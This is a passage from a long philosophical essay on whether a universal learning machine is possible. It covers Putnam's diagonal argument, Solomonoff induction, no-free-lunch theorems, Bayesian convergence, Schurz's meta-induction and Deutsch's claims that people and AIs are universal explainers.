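In 1963, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that Carnap's programme could not succeed. He reasoned that if every hypothesis had a correct degree of confirmation, a machine that predicted by those degrees would be a "cleverest possible" learning machine, and "a moron (or an electronic computer)" could do science. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam thought this was a hidden consequence of what Carnap wanted,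 and did not accuse Carnap of believing it.

Putnam set two conditions for such a machine:

- *It learns every computable pattern.* If some program generates the digits, the machine eventually gives each true next digit a probability above one half, and keeps doing so.
- *It is computable.* A program can work out its predictions.

Together these two conditions describe a universal learner, a single procedure that would eventually predict every pattern any machine could predict. Putnam proved that no procedure can meet both.

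### The diagonal argument

Take any computable predictor. Someone can use it to write a sequence of digits in this way:

1. Compute the probability that the predictor gives to the first digit being a 1. If it is more than one half, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
2. Feed that digit to the predictor and compute the probability it now gives to a 1. Again, write 0 if this is more than one half and 1 otherwise.
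3. Continue like this forever.

The predictor never gives the true next digit a probability above one half, however many digits it has seen. But the steps above are a program for generating the sequence, so the sequence is computable and the predictor has failed to learn a computable pattern. Program D used the same trick against program A, which was supposed to decide every statement of arithmetic.

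Here is what happens with Laplace's rule:

| Digits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next digit | Probability the rule gave that digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

A child would spot the pattern in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on within a few digits. Laplace's rule counts the 1s and ignores their order, so even after a million digits it predicts the next one no better than a coin toss.

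Keeping separate counts for digits that follow a 1 and digits that follow a 0 would repair the rule. After nine 1s, each followed by a 0, it would give a 0 after the next 1 a probability of 10/11. But Putnam's steps also work on the repaired rule. They produce 1, 1, 0 and then 1, 1, 0, 0 over and over, which the child would also spot. Keeping separate counts for each pair of preceding digits would repair the rule again, but a third sequence would defeat that version. Every repair leaves other patterns that the rule misses, although they become less obvious.

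Carnap replied that a rule need not learn every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a law on which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap said that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to learn only "laws of finite span", on which each observation depends only on a fixed number of those just before it. Laplace's rule still fails by this standard, because it can't learn the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, in which each digit depends only on the previous one. But a more elaborate rule could learn every strict pattern of finite span, and only sequences of a kind Carnap was happy to ignore could defeat it. His reply is consistent, but it gives up on a universal learner. It also relies on an opinion about which laws nature might follow, and that opinion could be wrong.

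### Mixing every program

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff took up Carnap's project in 1964, independently of Putnam. Like Carnap, he wanted to predict from past data without first stating a scientific law. He proposed combining the predictions of every possible program. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous a few years later.

Each program starts with a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so a 10-bit program starts at 1/1,024. After each digit, the method multiplies every program's weight by the probability that program gave the digit. The overall prediction is the average of the programs' predictions, weighted by their current weights. This is Bayes' rule with a prior that favours short programs, and its supporters regard it as an exact version of Occam's razor.

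A mixture of three predictors shows how it works. The first treats each digit as a fair coin toss and starts with a weight of 1/2. The second always predicts 1, and the third alternates between 1 and 0, starting with 1. Each of these two starts with a weight of 1/4. After the digits 1, 0, 1, 0, the first predictor's weight has fallen to 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 and the second's to 0. The third's is still 1/4, or 8/32, which is 8/9 of the remaining weight. The mixture therefore gives a probability of 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 94%, that the next digit is 1, while Laplace's rule gives 50%.

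Predictions based on the full mixture can be wrong only a limited number of times on any sequence that a program can produce. Suppose that the shortest program for a sequence is 1,000 bits long, about the length of 125 characters of plain text. That program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and never loses any of it, because it is never wrong. The probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence therefore never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This probability is the product of the probabilities that the mixture gives to the successive digits. If someone always guesses the digit with the higher probability, each wrong guess means that the true digit had a probability of at most one half, so the product falls by at least half. This can happen at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence goes on forever.

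Mathematicians usually state the guarantee in terms of total error, where the error on each digit is the probability that the mixture gave to the wrong one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the bound for a sequence with a description of k bits as

total error ≤ k × ln 2 + a constant

where ln 2 is about 0.693. It follows from the same product. If p is the probability given to the true digit, the error 1 − p is never more than −ln p, and the sum of −ln p over all the digits is at most k × ln 2. For a pattern of 1,000 bits, the total error over an infinite sequence is about 693, plus the constant. A person who guessed at random according to the mixture's probabilities could expect at most about that many mistakes.

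The guarantee is less useful for short sequences. As Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, if the shortest program that generates the sequence is longer than the part seen so far, the bound allows every guess to have been wrong. The bound also doesn't determine when the errors occur, so nobody can tell whether more will follow.

The guarantee is also weaker if only some of the digits follow a pattern. In 00 11 00 00 11, every second digit repeats the one before it, but the others may be random. The mixture's error on the predictable digits shrinks to zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some patterns it shrinks so slowly that the total error has no upper limit. They also prove a limit for the sum of the squared errors, but it grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, so for a 1,000-bit program it would be too large to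 be useful.

### What the mixture costs

The mixture learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. The difficulty is that some programs get stuck and never produce another digit, and no program can reliably identify all of them in advance. Solomonoff and Levin's version therefore includes them, so the probabilities it gives to a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than 1. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that such probabilities are incoherent. They can be rescaled to add up to 1, but there are several ways to do this.

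The mixture also depends on the programming language, since a program may be short in one language and long in another. Suppose someone has seen ten 0s. In most languages, the shortest program for endless 0s is shorter than the shortest program for ten 0s followed by endless 1s. But anyone could design a language with a one-letter command for the second sequence, and a mixture based on that language might give a high probability to a 1 coming next. The language can still express the same programs as the others, and nothing in the theory rules it out.

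Solomonoff's defenders reply that the choice of language hardly matters in the long run. A program in one language can run in another with an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the language adds only a constant to the bound on errors. But that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. With a language built to favor a change after a trillion 0s, the mixture could predict wrongly at that point, and its later accuracy would not help someone who had to make a decision then.

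The problem is worse for a machine that acts. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, uses a mixture of all computable environments to choose the actions with the greatest expected reward. Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of language can trap it permanently. They construct a mixture that assigns a very high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. If that probability is about 95%, the agent sticks to the routine as long as it expects more than 5% of the maximum reward from doing so. Following the routine never produces evidence against this environment, which looks exactly like a harmless one until the agent departs from the routine.

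A predictor avoids this trap because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter accept that making the agent explore more would help. But AIXI shows that a mind able to represent every computable world may still never unlearn a bias. Temple's universal minds may be capable of more than AIXI, but he would need to explain why one of them would look for evidence against its own bias.

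### A second diagonal argument

Supporters of the mixture can grant that it is not computable and still call it the best possible learning machine. Nobody can prove that nature follows a computable pattern, but perhaps the mixture succeeds if any method does. Sterkenburg compares this argument with Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach gave up on proving that induction works and tried to show that it works if anything can.

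The mixture does have a guarantee of this kind. It gives every sequence at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that a k-bit program gives it, even if no program could generate that sequence. So the mixture's total loss, the sum of −log₂ p over all digits, never exceeds the program's by more than k. On the ladder of guarantees, this is a strong version of the guarantee to do nearly as well as the best available method.

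But the mixture can be the best possible machine only if it is itself a machine. It seems to qualify in Levin's framework, which uses a weaker standard than computability. A program can approximate the mixture's probability for any finite sequence from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The estimate never falls and eventually gets arbitrarily close, though nobody can tell how close it is at a given moment. If methods that can be approximated this way count as machines, the mixture seems to be one of them, and as good as any other up to a constant.

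Sterkenburg found that the mixture's predictions cannot be approached steadily from below. The probability that the next digit is a 1 is the probability of the longer sequence divided by that of the sequence so far. Estimates of both rise as the computation continues, so their ratio may go up or down. He shows that no other computation could approach it steadily from below either. If one could, someone could write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed one half, which must happen because endless 1s are a computable pattern. They could then write a 0 and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the mixture gives every 0 in it a probability below one half. The mixture therefore makes infinitely many errors, which contradicts its guarantee for computable sequences.

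At most, a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction after any number of swings in both directions. If such methods count as machines, Putnam's original steps construct, for each one, a sequence that it never learns but that another machine of the same kind would predict. Sterkenburg shows that weakening the standard further doesn't help, and concludes that "Putnam's argument stands."

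### Can it still serve as an ideal?

Solomonoff thought the mixture could still be a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate as well as they can. This isn't unreasonable, since the idea of a perfect circle helps people judge wheels even though no one can draw one.

Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that this ideal gives almost no guidance. For any computable predictor, however bad, there is some programming language in which it counts as an approximation to the mixture. The advice to approximate the ideal amounts to considering as many hypotheses as possible, and any approximation we can run loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. He thinks it is more helpful to accept that every practical learning method makes restrictive assumptions, and to work out which assumptions suit the problem.

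Neth makes a related objection, that two of the defenders' answers to critics don't work together. Defenders answer the complaint that the choice of language is arbitrary by saying that mixtures in different languages almost certainly converge on the same predictions. But this convergence need not hold for the approximations they recommend because nobody can compute the mixture itself. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. They can then disagree forever, and in some cases more evidence drives them further apart. Defenders could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would be the kind of assumption about the world that the mixture was supposed to avoid.

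A defender might say that the approximations are only tools for calculating, and that the reasoner's real probabilities are those of the mixture. Neth doubts that any physical being, human or machine, could have a prior that no computer can calculate.

These objections are convincing against the claim that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction, but less damaging to the more modest hope that a computable method could learn a very wide range of patterns. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) describes a short program that eventually learns every sequence that some program can generate fast enough, taking fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce the first n digits once n is large. After n digits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that fits the data to predict the next digit. Putnam's method still produces a sequence that defeats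 it, but generating that sequence takes so long that nobody would ever see more than the beginning.

So an algorithm can eventually be right about every pattern that a computer could generate in a realistic amount of time. That is far more than Temple's slogan suggests. But this holds only if the data follow such a pattern exactly, and there is no known limit on how long the errors will continue. The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. After only 100 digits, it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next prediction, which would take about 2 × 10³⁵ years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second.

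Legg also considers learners for all patterns up to a certain complexity, without a limit on time. Such learners exist, but a program that learns every pattern of up to n bits must be roughly n bits long. Beyond a certain point, probably on the order of 1,000 bits, no proof from a given set of axioms can show that a particular program has this ability. Someone could therefore have an extremely powerful learner without being able to prove it.

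### Whether people escape

Putnam thought that scientists do something Carnap's machine could not. In his account, people propose hypotheses over time, and scientists use the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If the true hypothesis is computable and someone eventually proposes it, scientists who follow this method will come to accept it and never abandon it. This is close to Popper's picture of science as guessing and eliminating errors.

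The method's success depends on where the proposals come from. No program can list exactly the computable hypotheses, again because some programs get stuck. So if a computable process generates the proposals, it will miss some computable pattern, and the method is no better off than Carnap's. If the process is not computable, scientists may escape Putnam's argument, but Sterkenburg asks how anyone would know that human invention is not computable. Following the philosophers Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, he also asks why Carnap's methods should not have access to the same proposals. A machine that uses Bayes' rule could add people's hypotheses to its own as they appear.

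If a computer can simulate a human brain, as Temple's own views suggest, then Putnam's argument applies directly to people. A program could simulate a woman called Alice, show the simulated Alice a series of digits, find out which digit she thinks is more likely to come next, and write the other one. The real Alice, in the same circumstances, would do no better on this sequence than by tossing a coin. Guessing at random wouldn't help her, because, as Legg explains, the program could estimate how likely she is to guess each digit and write the less likely one. Asking her colleagues wouldn't help either, since a larger program could simulate them too.

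Alice can still predict the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, which defeats Laplace's rule, and a program that contains a simulation of Alice can predict the sequence that defeats her. Every computable reasoner, human or artificial, fails on some sequence that another reasoner could learn easily. This supports claim (1) but not claim (5), because an AI that fails on some sequences could still be much better than Alice at predicting rain.

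## What learning algorithms can promise

David Wolpert published a theorem in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) which implies that all learning methods, sensible or silly, are equally accurate on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems. This seems to rule out a learner that fails on some sequences but still does well on nearly every problem people meet. Computer scientists call this theorem and several related results no-free-lunch theorems.

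### Red, blue and white berries

Suppose two foragers, Ida and Max, find red, blue and white berries. Each colour is either edible or poisonous, so there are eight possible rules. They learn whether red and blue are edible, and have to guess about white. If red and blue are alike, Ida guesses that white is the same. If they differ, she guesses that white is edible. Max always guesses the opposite of Ida.

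| Red | Blue | White | Ida | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edible | edible | edible | right | wrong |
| edible | edible | poisonous | wrong | right |
| edible | poisonous | edible | right | wrong |
| edible | poisonous | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | edible | edible | right | wrong |
| poisonous | edible | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | edible | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

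Each of them is wrong under four of the eight rules, and no other method would do better, because learning about red and blue always leaves exactly two rules that disagree about white. Any guess is right under one and wrong under the other.

Wolpert proved the same for any finite number of inputs and applied it to cross-validation, a common way of choosing between learning methods. In cross-validation, a researcher trains each method on part of the data, tests it on the rest and keeps the one that does best. Averaged over all possible rules, this is no more accurate on new cases than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method that does worst.

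The theorem also limits people. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies it to scientists and concludes that if one scientist predicts better than another in some possible universes, the other predicts better in the rest. This holds even if all those universes have produced the same data so far.

### Should all rules count equally?

The averages give each of the eight rules the same weight, which amounts to assuming that a fair coin was tossed for each colour. Red and blue then carry no information about white, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally well. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) quotes earlier critics who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

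Weighting the rules differently changes the result. Suppose every colour has the same unknown chance of being edible, and all values of that chance are equally likely, as in Yudkowsky's first urn. The two rules that make all three colours alike then each have probability 1/4, and the other six each have probability 1/12. Ida is now wrong a third of the time, and Max is wrong two thirds of the time.

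Wolpert uses equal weights as a tool, without claiming that all rules really are equally likely, and says that anyone who prefers other weights has to justify them. He also averaged over all possible weightings of the rules and again found a tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average counts all weightings equally, which needs justifying just as much as the first one did. They also argue that equal weights are not neutral, citing the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who points out that for an endless series of digits such weights imply certainty that no program could generate the series.

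The critics seem right that the theorem doesn't make all learners equal. But a weaker result holds without any assumption about weights. For every method that goes from data alone to a conclusion, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. Putnam's argument is one example. Some learners can still be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot in which every predictor has a rival that succeeds wherever that predictor does and in further situations too, so no predictor is best.

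### Guarantees relative to a hypothesis class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that most standard learning algorithms need a hypothesis class as well as data. This class is the set of possible answers the algorithm can consider, and someone has to supply it. It makes sense to ask how well an algorithm does with the class it is given.

For example, a company might write 1,000 candidate rules for recognising spam and have a program pick the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on 10,000 labelled emails. On average, the chosen rule's error rate on new emails exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

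√(ln N ÷ 2n)

where N is the number of rules and n the number of examples. Here that is √(6.9 ÷ 20,000), or 1.9 percentage points. If the best rule gets 5% of emails wrong, the chosen one gets at most 6.9% wrong on average. The bound works because a rule's error rate on 10,000 emails is typically within about half a percentage point of its true rate. With many rules, a few will look better than they are by more than that, but the largest such fluke grows very slowly with the number of rules. A million rules would raise the margin only to 2.6 points.

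A program that picked the rule with the *most* mistakes would end up as close to the worst rule in the class as a program that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes gets to the best one. So Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is absurd to call the two programs equally justified. They know of no condition under which the first program would do better with the same class.

The bound makes no assumption about which rules are good, but it does assume that old and new emails come independently from the same unchanging source, which stops being true when spammers change their tactics. Even when that holds, if the best of the 1,000 rules is wrong 45% of the time, the chosen one will be about as bad. The company can't solve this by including every possible rule. With a million possible emails there are 2^1,000,000 rules, and the margin becomes 589 percentage points, which is too wide to guarantee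 anything.

Wolpert also objects that these guarantees average over all the samples a given truth might produce, while the company has one sample and doesn't know the truth. He argues that a low error rate on the sample makes a low error rate on unseen emails probable only if one assumes something about which truths are likely. This is logically correct. Someone who counts all rules equally must attribute the 5% error rate to luck and expect 50% on emails unlike any in the sample. But if coin tosses had decided the labels, the chance that any of 1,000 fixed rules would do so well on 10,000 different emails would be less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Counting all rules equally means expecting 50% even after such a result, so it is not a very good reason to distrust the spam filter.

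A program can also help to choose the class. With 10,000 examples, half for training and half for testing, it can choose among 100 learning methods, and the expected error rate of its choice is at most 2.1 percentage points above that of the best method. But someone still has to list the 100 methods. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the general point that someone also has to choose any procedure for deciding whether a set of options is adequate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that asking what justifies the class soon leads out of machine learning and back to Hume. A Popperian could treat the class as a conjecture and replace it if all its rules do badly.

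Neural networks, the technology behind language models, fit this description less well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it is hard to separate the method from the class, and that researchers were still debating why the networks work as well as they do.

### When evidence overwhelms the prior

A Bayesian's prior serves the same role as the hypothesis class. People often answer the charge that priors are arbitrary by saying that enough evidence will bring people with different priors into agreement. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 70% of the time, and 70% of the tosses do land heads. The table shows the probability that each of four people assigns to the coin being biased.

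| Before any tosses | After 20 tosses | After 100 tosses | After 200 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.9% | 99.997% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 36.5% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 0.4% | 93% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results of 100 tosses are about 3,700 times as probable with a biased coin as with a fair one, so everyone multiplies their odds that the coin is biased by that number. The first two people soon agree, and the third needs only a few hundred tosses to join them. The fourth, like the most extreme believer in faked moon landings, will never agree with the others.

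A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins generalises the first three rows. If two people agree about which events have zero probability, each is certain that enough shared evidence will bring their predictions together. They might still agree on something false if both gave the truth zero probability.

A prior must give the truth some chance, but that isn't always enough. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) reviews results that the statistician David Freedman proved in the 1960s. If an experiment has finitely many possible outcomes, like the roll of a die, it is enough for the prior to give some probability to every range of values around the truth, however narrow. But if the number of possible outcomes is unlimited, as when someone counts the customers in a shop, a prior can meet this condition and still mislead. For any two hypotheses about the chances, if one is true, some prior that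 doesn't exclude it will make a reasoner more and more confident of the other. In a precise mathematical sense, most priors that exclude nothing fail for most hypotheses of this kind, though some priors always succeed.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot's own criticism is about how confident Bayesians must be in themselves. Suppose someone sees an endless series of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. No finite number of digits settles this. So whatever an open-minded reasoner has seen, some further digits would push her probability for "periodic" above one half, and others would push it below.

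Suppose Ann and Ben take turns adding digits to the series, as many as they like each time. On every turn, Ben first adds digits that raise the reasoner's probability above one half, then digits that lower it below one half. Whatever Ann does, the reasoner changes her mind infinitely often and never settles on the truth. Belot calls a kind of series typical if Ben can always force the result to be of that kind, so the series on which an open-minded reasoner fails this way are typical. Yet the laws of probability, in their usual form, require her to give these series a total probability of zero, which means she must be certain that she will get the answer right in the end.

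Belot grants that non-Bayesian methods fail on such series too. He objects that a Bayesian, unlike someone who uses another method, can't admit that their method might fail.

But "typical" in Belot's sense does not mean "likely". Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, consider someone who thinks the digits come from tosses of a fair coin. She should be certain that the share of 1s will approach one half, even though series with this property are untypical. (Ben could keep the share from approaching one half by adding ever longer runs of 1s.) Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue on similar grounds that requiring people to take typical series seriously would force them into extreme opinions of another kind. They think modesty should instead mean letting new facts settle disputes between rivals, and they use Blackwell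 and Dubins's theorem to spell this out.

Nielsen and Stewart think this misses Belot's best argument, that humility should be *permitted*, whether or not it is required. *Bayesian humility* (Elga 2015) shows that Bayesians can permit it if they give up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. De Finetti had already rejected this rule because it forbids a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Under the rule, the tickets' probabilities would have to add up to 1, but equal probabilities add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive.

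This seems a reasonable way out for Bayesians. Either way, Belot has shown that a reasoner can be coherent and certain of reaching the truth without any guarantee of reaching it.

### Weighting predictors by past success

One guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong and the future doesn't resemble the past. Suppose ten predictors each give a probability of rain every day, and a program uses these to make its own forecast. A forecast's error, which is between 0 and 1, is the probability it gave to the outcome that didn't happen.

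The obvious method, copying whichever predictor has the smallest total error so far, can fail badly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this method "follow the leader". Suppose one predictor always says rain, another always says dry, and the program copies the first when they are tied. If the weather alternates between dry and rainy, starting with a dry day, then after 1,000 days the program has been wrong every day, while each predictor has been wrong on only 500.

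Averaging the predictions and shifting the weights gradually is safer. All predictors start with a weight of 1. After each day, the program multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−0.136 × error), so a completely wrong forecast reduces the weight by about 13%. The program's next forecast is the weighted average of the predictions.

The proof compares two facts about the total weight. It can never be less than the weight of the best predictor, which falls slowly because that predictor makes few errors. But whenever the program's own forecast is bad, the predictors with most of the weight must have done badly, so the total falls quickly. The program therefore can't do much worse than the best predictor. With N predictors, T days and a rate of adjustment r, the algebra gives

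excess error ≤ (ln N ÷ r) + (r × T ÷ 8)

A small r makes the program slow to find the best predictor, and a large one makes it overreact to bad luck. For 10 predictors and 1,000 days, the best choice is about 0.136. Each term is then about 17, so the program's total error exceeds the best predictor's by at most 34. This limit holds even if an adversary chooses the weather each day to make the program do badly.

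The bound grows slowly. With a million predictors it is 83, and over a million days with ten predictors it is about 1,070, or roughly 0.1% a day. If one of the ten predictors is a human forecaster, the program can't fall far behind her, though it needs to see her forecasts before making its own. Solomonoff's mixture extends a similar idea to every computable predictor, but no program can compute it.

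This result is compatible with Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose the program uses just two predictors, one that always predicts rain and one that always predicts dry weather. Over 1,000 days, the program's total error is never more than 19 above that of the always-rain predictor, and if it never rains, it is at least 981 below. Averaged over all possible weather, the program and the always-rain predictor still have the same total error of 500, because the program gains a lot in a few very regular worlds and loses a little in many irregular ones. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in could sensibly prefer the program, even without thinking that regular worlds are more likely.

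### Schurz's answer to Hume

Schurz (2023) uses guarantees of this kind to answer Hume. He accepts that the past success of induction can't justify it without circularity, so he tries to show that induction is optimal rather than reliable. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* describes the result as a refinement of Reichenbach's argument that induction works if anything can.

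Schurz first points to a mathematical proof that, in every possible world, weighting methods by past success, or "meta-induction", is in the long run as good as the best method available. This step needs no assumption about nature, so it is not circular. He then observes that methods that project past patterns into the future have so far predicted much better than rivals such as fortune-telling. A meta-inductivist should therefore give them most of the weight. If a fortune-teller started to predict better than the meteorologists, the weight would gradually shift to her.

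Wolpert has claimed that this favours an induction-friendly prior. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, disagrees, saying that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior. He is right about this, because the proof uses no prior.

The guarantee is relative to the best available predictor, which may be poor. If the best of the ten has a total error of 480 over 1,000 days, the guarantee allows the program 514, which is worse than the 500 it would get by saying 50% every day. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, concedes that in a world where induction works badly, it may only be the "best of a bad lot". The guarantee also covers only methods that somebody has thought of and added to the pool, so it can't replace inventing new theories, which Popper cared about.

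The guarantee also concerns total error over many rounds, whereas Hume asked about the next sunrise. If the sun failed to rise tomorrow, the program would lose at most one point and adjust its weights. Schurz has given a good reason to keep relying on induction for now, which is different from a reason to believe that the sun will rise. His reason may be enough for someone choosing how to make predictions.

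### The cost of Bayesian inference

Updating ten weights for 1,000 days takes 10,000 multiplications, which a phone can do instantly. Coherent reasoning about many connected facts can take far more computation. The mammogram example had four joint states because it had two yes-or-no variables, cancer and the test result. Thirty such variables, such as a patient's possible diseases, symptoms and test results, have 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) joint states, and a full set of probabilities needs a number for each. With 300 variables, there are more joint states than atoms in the observable universe.

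Programmers can save space if most variables don't affect each other directly. If each of the thirty depends directly on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough to determine all the rest. Such a list of direct dependencies is called a Bayesian network. But calculating a probability from it may still take far too long. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, so any program that could always do it quickly could also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

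School timetables are one such puzzle. A network can represent each yes-or-no choice in the timetable as a coin toss and add a variable that is "yes" only if the choices follow all the school's rules. The probability of that "yes" is above zero exactly when a valid timetable exists.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that rough answers are no easier in the worst case. Suppose a program could quickly estimate any probability in a network, given some evidence, with an error of less than one half. Someone could use it to estimate how likely the first choice is to be "yes", given that the timetable breaks no rules, then choose "yes" if the estimate is above one half and "no" otherwise. If only one option can work, the true probability is 0 or 1, so the estimate is close enough to identify the right one. If both can work, either will do. Repeating this for every choice would produce a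 valid timetable whenever there is one.

These proofs cover worst cases, and many real problems are easier. For example, exact inference is fast when the connections in a network form a tree. But the facts of medicine or politics may not form a tree, so an AI that reasons about them has to use shortcuts that sometimes break the laws of probability. People have to use such shortcuts too, since the proofs apply to brains as far as we know.

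## Whether an AI could be more rational than any person

If brains and computers face the same limits, perhaps neither can become more rational than the other. Temple relies on a similar idea to argue for claim (5), that AIs will not be more rational than people. He thought that people are universal knowledge creators, that any real AI would be one too, and that a universal mind can correct whatever biases it starts with. If so, a mind's design would make little difference in the long run.

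### Deutsch's argument from universal computers

The idea comes from David Deutsch, who helped found quantum computing. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they can understand anything that any other being can. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why this should also hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Deutsch means a program capable of every kind of thinking that people do.

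Deutsch first argues that a brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can run, limited only by its speed and memory. People can add more of both.

Deutsch then considers whether some ideas might be beyond us for another reason, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks this is possible. Deutsch replies that if an idea required a special part of the brain, that part would exchange electrical signals and chemicals with the rest, so people could build a device that computed the right signals and attach it to a brain that lacked the part.

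This is a good argument that an AGI is possible, but it doesn't show that people are universal explainers. Every laptop is a universal computer, but a laptop with only a spreadsheet installed will never explain anything. Universal hardware means that someone could install a better program, not that the program already running will become one.

Patel pressed Deutsch on this point by citing an American literacy survey. Between 21% and 24% of adults scored at the lowest level, where people can't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether these adults could have invented the theory of quantum computing, and Deutsch said that they could in principle. He thinks such differences are a matter of software, meaning ideas, interests and culture, except in people with brain damage. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough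 to learn it, though nothing about the friend's brain prevents him.

Patel thought a simpler explanation was that some brains work better than others, and cited identical twins raised apart who still had very similar IQ scores. Deutsch answered that the twins might share some unknown trait that affects how adults treat them. He had no evidence for such a trait, but even if he is right, claim (5) is doubtful. If software alone can leave one healthy adult unable to add up a deposit slip while another invents quantum computing, then minds with equal potential can differ enormously for a lifetime. An AI with better software could differ from people by just as much.

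### Are there half-minds?

Temple wrote in the 2011 thread that there are no half-minds, just as there are no half-computers. He thought a system either isn't a mind yet or can do anything any mind can do, apart from odd exceptions such as a program with a stored answer to every possible question.

The comparison with computers has some merit, because even very simple machines can be universal. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch said that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Manufacturers use universal chips because they are cheaper than circuits that can only run a washing machine. Pinker, a psychologist, replied that nobody would want to play a modern video game on such a chip.

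But half-computers do exist. One example is a machine that can produce zero, add one to a number, pick out one of its inputs and repeat steps, but has to fix the number of repetitions before it starts. It can add, multiply, find prime numbers, sort lists and compute nearly every other function that people have a use for. Temple's critic in the thread described a machine with the same abilities except repetition, and said that it could compute most functions but not all. In fact, that machine can't even add two inputs together.

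This machine still isn't universal. For any number n, an ordinary computer can take the nth of the machine's programs, run it on n, and add one to the result. The machine can't compute this function, because each of its programs gives a different answer from the function on at least one number.

Temple replied that the critic's machine was not a mind, because a mind can create knowledge about all kinds of topics, such as engineering and art. That makes his claim true largely by definition. It also makes the claim less helpful, because a system that isn't a mind in this sense may still be right more often than people on a great many questions.

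Animals are another hard case. Patel described a cat that jumps from a countertop onto a door handle to open the door, which looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch attributed this to a sophisticated program in the cat's genes. He sees no creativity in a wolf chasing a rabbit either, because although the wolf has never seen that arrangement of trees, another wolf would do the same in its place. He may be right about wolves, but his view is difficult to test, because someone can attribute anything an animal or a machine achieves to a complicated but uncreative program.

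Some brain damage is so severe that a person can't do what an ape can. Deutsch accepts that there isn't much difference between people just above and just below the point where the brain's hardware becomes the obstacle.

### Two universal computers

Suppose that minds come in only two kinds, and that people and AGIs are both universal. They could still differ in speed. Two universal computers can run the same programs, but one may be a million times faster than the other.

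With unlimited time, Slow can work out anything that Quick can. But a weather forecast that takes Quick an hour takes Slow 114 years. If both have to forecast tomorrow's weather by tonight, Slow must use a much cruder method, and its forecasts will be worse. Quick can also look for mistakes faster, checking a million objections to a plan in the time Slow takes to check one.

Universal computers can also differ in how often they make errors. Suppose a calculation has ten million steps, and Slow gets one step in a million wrong while Quick gets one in a trillion wrong. Quick completes the calculation without a mistake 99.999% of the time, and Slow about once in 22,000 attempts.

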